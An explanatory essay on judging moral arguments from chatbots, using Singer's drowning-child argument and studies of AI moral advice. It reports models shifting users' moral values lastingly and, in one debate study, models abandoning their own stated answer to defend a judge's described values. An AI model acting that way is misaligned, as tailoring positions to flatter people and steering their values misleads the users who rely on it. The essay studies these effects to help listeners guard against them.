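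A more decisive listener learns less from this exercise. Someone who finds a flaw in exactly one of the two cases on every question could have almost any ratio, because they may be refuting the false cases or just the ones they dislike. On factual questions, they could check an answer key to find out which.

### Two views of what makes a moral claim true

A *moral realist* thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. On this view, Bayes' rule applies as before, and the survival ratio has a definite value, though nobody can measure it. A realist who believes that people's sense of what is plausible tends to follow the moral facts can set the ratio above 1. It should stay close to 1 for a realist who suspects that evolution and upbringing shaped that sense for reasons unrelated to those facts. This disagreement is also philosophical, and a chatbot could write a good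 case for either side.

Other people take a moral claim to be true for them if they would accept it after enough informed reflection. The claim is then a prediction about themselves, which they can partly test. Suppose a chatbot argues for 50 moral claims, and a listener finds no flaw in the arguments for 45 of them. Over the next few months she hears the other side, thinks it over, and accepts 20 of the claims. The 45 include all 20 claims she accepted and 25 of the 30 she rejected, so her survival ratio is (20/20)/(25/30), or 1.2.

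Even this is only an approximation, since a few months of thought may not be enough. It also assumes that her reflection was her own, but a persuader may have influenced that too.

### Taking Singer's argument apart

Even without an answer key, a listener can check parts of a moral argument. A famous example comes from Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which argues that people in rich countries have a duty to give much more to people in need. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, Singer says, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the essay, set out the argument in four premises:

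1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. We can prevent some of it by donating to effective charities instead of buying things.
3. We could give up many of our purchases without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Chappell and Meissner call this the *rescue principle*.

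The conclusion is that we ought to donate instead of making those purchases.

| Part of the argument | What the listener can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Whether they agree | The claim itself |
| Premise 2 | Trials and cost estimates | Ordinary uncertainty about the data |
| Premise 3 | How much they would miss each purchase | What counts as morally significant |
| Premise 4 | Whether it fits their other moral judgments | Whether those judgments are right |
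| The step to the conclusion | The form of the argument | Nothing, once they have fixed what the words mean |

Singer offers no argument for the first premise and tells readers who reject it that they "need read no further", but few people will reject it.

#### The facts and the logic

Premise 2 can be checked like any other factual claim. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates that saving a life with mosquito nets cost about $5,500 on average for 2022–2024, with each net costing about $6. These figures support the premise but not everything Singer has said in its favour. In a later article that Chappell and Meissner quote, he writes that the cost of a new shirt or a night out can mean the difference between life and death for more than one person. At GiveWell's figures, the $60 someone might spend on a night out would buy ten nets, which is about 1% of the cost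 of saving one life.

The closest version of the pond case is therefore one where the rescuer ruins a $5,500 suit. Chappell and Meissner think the rescuer would still have a duty to wade in, and many listeners will agree. But a listener who never looked up the cost would have answered only the easier question about muddy clothes.

Checking the facts can also show how demanding the moral premise has to be. *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020) quotes an argument by Singer and Matthew Lindauer that won a contest for persuading people to donate. Its premises are that $25 can prevent somebody from going blind and that most parents would pay $25,000 to save their own child's sight. To justify the donation, the suffering of a child in a poor country only has to matter more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child. If the true cost were $2,500, that child's suffering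 would have to matter more than a tenth as much.

The logic holds for any single purchase, but it doesn't follow that we should give up all such purchases, because small sacrifices can add up to a large one. Chappell and Meissner point out that losing one second of life is trivial, but losing enough of them means losing your whole life. They suggest applying the principle to a person's whole pattern of giving, which leaves room for the projects that matter most to that person but still requires more than almost anyone gives. If a chatbot goes straight from "skip this jacket" to "give away your spare income", the listener can spot the missing step without settling any moral question.

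#### Consistency with other judgments

Someone who thinks saving the child is a duty but giving to charity is optional needs to find a relevant difference between the two. Chappell and Meissner, who are sympathetic to Singer, test several possible differences by changing the pond example. They test distance by moving the pond to another country and letting you save the child by pressing a button. They add bystanders who do nothing to test whether it matters that others could help. They think you would still have to act in both versions, so neither difference would make giving optional.

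This kind of check can show that a listener's judgments conflict, but not which one to give up. The result also depends on who picks the cases. In another variation, the ponds form an endless line, each with a drowning child, and it no longer seems so wrong to take a break sometimes and let a child drown. A source can present the single pond to argue for the duty, or the endless line to argue against it. The listener's reaction to either case is genuine, but because the source chose which reaction to bring out, it is filtered evidence of what the listener believes overall. Before changing a principle to fit a case, it is worth asking for cases that support the opposite conclusion.

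Another reply to Singer is that rescue works like informal insurance. Everyone agrees to help in rare emergencies because anyone might need help, and that agreement doesn't cover constant poverty. Chappell and Meissner object that such an agreement would also leave out a drowning person who could never return the favour. This is a good objection, but it relies on another intuition, and a defender of the insurance view could answer with one more. The exchange can go on indefinitely without reaching anything the listener could look up.

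#### How far each check can move belief

Suppose a listener gives the four premises probabilities of 99%, 60%, 90% and 40%, and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is 21%. Reading the evidence on charities raises the probability of the second premise to 95%, and the combined chance to 34%. If the evidence had instead lowered that premise to 10%, the combined chance would have fallen to 4%.

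Factual checks can do a lot of damage to a moral argument, but they can only support it up to a point. Even if the listener became certain of the other three premises, the chance that all four are true would be 40%, because that is their confidence in the rescue principle. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

Suppose a chatbot describes the drowning child so vividly that the listener's confidence in the rescue principle rises from 40% to 60%. The chance that all four premises are true then rises from 34% to 51%, a bigger increase than the evidence on charities produced. That change would be justified if the description had a likelihood ratio of 2.25. It might deserve that ratio if it reminded the listener of something they already believed, or a ratio of 1 if it only moved them emotionally. The text alone doesn't show which of these happened.

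How people respond doesn't settle it either. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) gave people a version of Singer's pond argument that included the claim that evolution explains why we favour nearby victims. It persuaded people to donate, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single child in need. Someone who feels moved to give after reading Singer can't tell from the feeling alone whether it came from the premises or from the thought of the drowning child.

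### AI systems that argue both ways

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

They then showed these answers to people considering one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, flipping a switch would send it down a track where it would kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. The advice moved people's judgments in both directions in both versions, and it reversed the majority's view about pushing the stranger. Four fifths of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice,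 but when they reported what they would have decided, their answers still leaned towards the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could identify the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may have been smaller.

Later experiments suggest that the reasons may contribute little. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to your uncle for the agreed $200 or to somebody online for $300. In the third study, with 663 people, an AI adviser recommended the selfish option and gave plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated.

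On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With plausible reasons, the shift was about 10 points, judging from the published averages, but the extra 3 points could easily be due to chance. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. In the second study, the adviser's earlier performance made no detectable difference, even when it had told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to do interpretive dance every day. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that adding a justification made no difference.

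These participants noticed when the reasons were ridiculous but otherwise mostly followed the recommendation. The researchers had assigned the adviser's side, so the recommendation was not evidence that that side was right.

Models can also move people away from whichever answer they start with. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against each participant's judgment on the two trolley cases. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on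 average, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out another explanation for these shifts, that extreme ratings often drift towards the middle by themselves. Participants found the chatbot that argued with them no more convincing than one that only made neutral conversation.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. Each version strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued from and left the other kind about the same.

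In a second study, with 274 Americans, the effects spread to subjects the chatbots had never mentioned. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the stronger attachment to rules made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 new policies they were asked about, from abortion rights to firearm restrictions. This makes it harder to check a principle against one's other judgments, because a long conversation may have already shifted those too. It would help to write them down before the conversation starts.

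Some experiments have found smaller effects. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions on controversial topics barely changed after a debate with a chatbot, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced many moral decisions but had less effect on those that depended on negative emotions. People may be easier to persuade on a dilemma they have never considered than on an issue where they already have a firm view.

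#### When models argue against their own position

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates on moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They first asked four models for their own answers, repeating and rephrasing each question, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

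All four models were more persuasive when defending the position they had given as their own. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which was which, it tended to rate the arguments *against* a model's own position as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Perhaps the judge shared many of the debaters' positions, so a weaker argument was enough to win. Whatever the reason, a listener shouldn't assume that the side with the more polished case is the one the model favours, or the right one.

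When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own answer, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead. It rarely switched when they didn't describe the judge. The advice to keep one's opinion out of the prompt therefore applies to one's values too.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Models with different training can agree because they share a bias, so a listener can't rely on their agreement alone. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. A listener can check for the bias towards "no" by asking a model whether an act is wrong and then, in a new conversation, whether it is acceptable. If the model answers "no" both times,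 it has contradicted itself, and its answers don't support either side.

The way the user tells the story can have a similar effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of these disputes, the verdict stayed the same after small changes in wording but flipped when the point of view changed. A user asking about a quarrel can check for this by also describing it as the other person would.

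Models can also drift in the same direction over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and suggests that the training text or the developers' views might be responsible. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found on 500 moral questions that models can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons, so their agreement with people on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones.

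Agreement is more informative when the sources had opposed instructions. If one model is told to argue from rights and another from consequences, and both arguments support the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on which theory is right. Both arguments could still be wrong if they share an assumption about whose interests count.

#### Stability over time

A second substitute for an answer key is whether the listener still accepts the conclusion weeks later. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, the two groups differed in deontological thinking by 0.90 standard deviations after the conversations and by 0.53 two weeks later. The gap in utilitarian thinking fell from 0.98 to 0.73. More than half of each effect therefore lasted, although the two chatbots had pushed people in different directions. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the shifts towards strictness and towards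 leniency both lasted two weeks without shrinking. Since these changes lasted whichever way the source pushed, their persistence is very little evidence that the source was right.

These results are especially awkward for the view that moral truth is whatever a person would accept on reflection. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, and the assignment still affected their answers two weeks later. If such differences never faded, there would be no single answer to what a participant would accept on reflection. Anyone who holds this view needs to say what kind of reflection counts, and should probably exclude reflection guided by a source that argues only one side.

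The second test is harder to pass after hearing the opposing case, a step neither experiment included. Even so, people can hold on to a false belief because it suits them. A plantation owner in 1800 could have read the best case against slavery, waited a year and found his opinion unchanged.

#### Questions that people have settled

One could also test a source on moral questions that people once disputed and now largely agree about, such as slavery or votes for women. A model that argues for the accepted side of twenty such questions has shown little, because its training text contains the outcome. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before each dispute was settled. Even that would measure agreement with present opinion, which may be wrong too. Settled questions may also be easier than the ones people still argue about.

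Settled questions are more useful for testing the *listener*. Suppose a listener asks the model for the best argument for each of 20 positions that almost everybody now rejects, and can't find a flaw in 12 of the arguments. Flaws are easier to find when the accepted answer is known, so on live questions the listener probably misses the flaws in at least 60% of arguments for false positions. The listener's survival ratio is then at most about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). This assumes that present opinion is right about those 20 positions, and that the model argues for them as well as it would on a live question.

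#### Debate before a judge

Researchers could tell that debate helped judges on factual questions only because they could check the judges' decisions against known answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that this need for a ground truth undercuts the use of debate in contested domains.

In Carro and colleagues' debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with every model arguing both sides. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same position. That position may have been stronger, or the judge may have favoured it from the start. Carro and colleagues think the judge's leanings played a substantial part. Skill also mattered, since the best debater, o3, won more than 70% of the time.

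Human judges who start on opposite sides would make a better test. If many of those who rejected H come to accept it, and few move the other way, their starting opinions can't be the whole explanation. But the same pattern would appear if H were simply more convenient to believe. For example, a debate about whether rich people have a duty to give might convert more people to "no" because that answer requires nothing of them.

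Passing all four of these tests supports a conclusion less than four independent successes would, because one mistake can produce all four results. Suppose that people today are wrong to care so little about how farmed fish die. Models trained on today's text would probably share the mistake, and so would the reader who reflects for a month and the judge who hears the debate. The list of settled questions would not reveal the mistake, because hardly anybody has disputed the prevailing view yet.

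The listener may still have to act. Someone unsure whether giving is a duty can donate anyway, because if the rescue principle is false, they have been generous and the nets still protect people from malaria. An unrefuted argument for deceiving a relative is riskier to follow, because if it is mistaken, the listener has wronged the relative.
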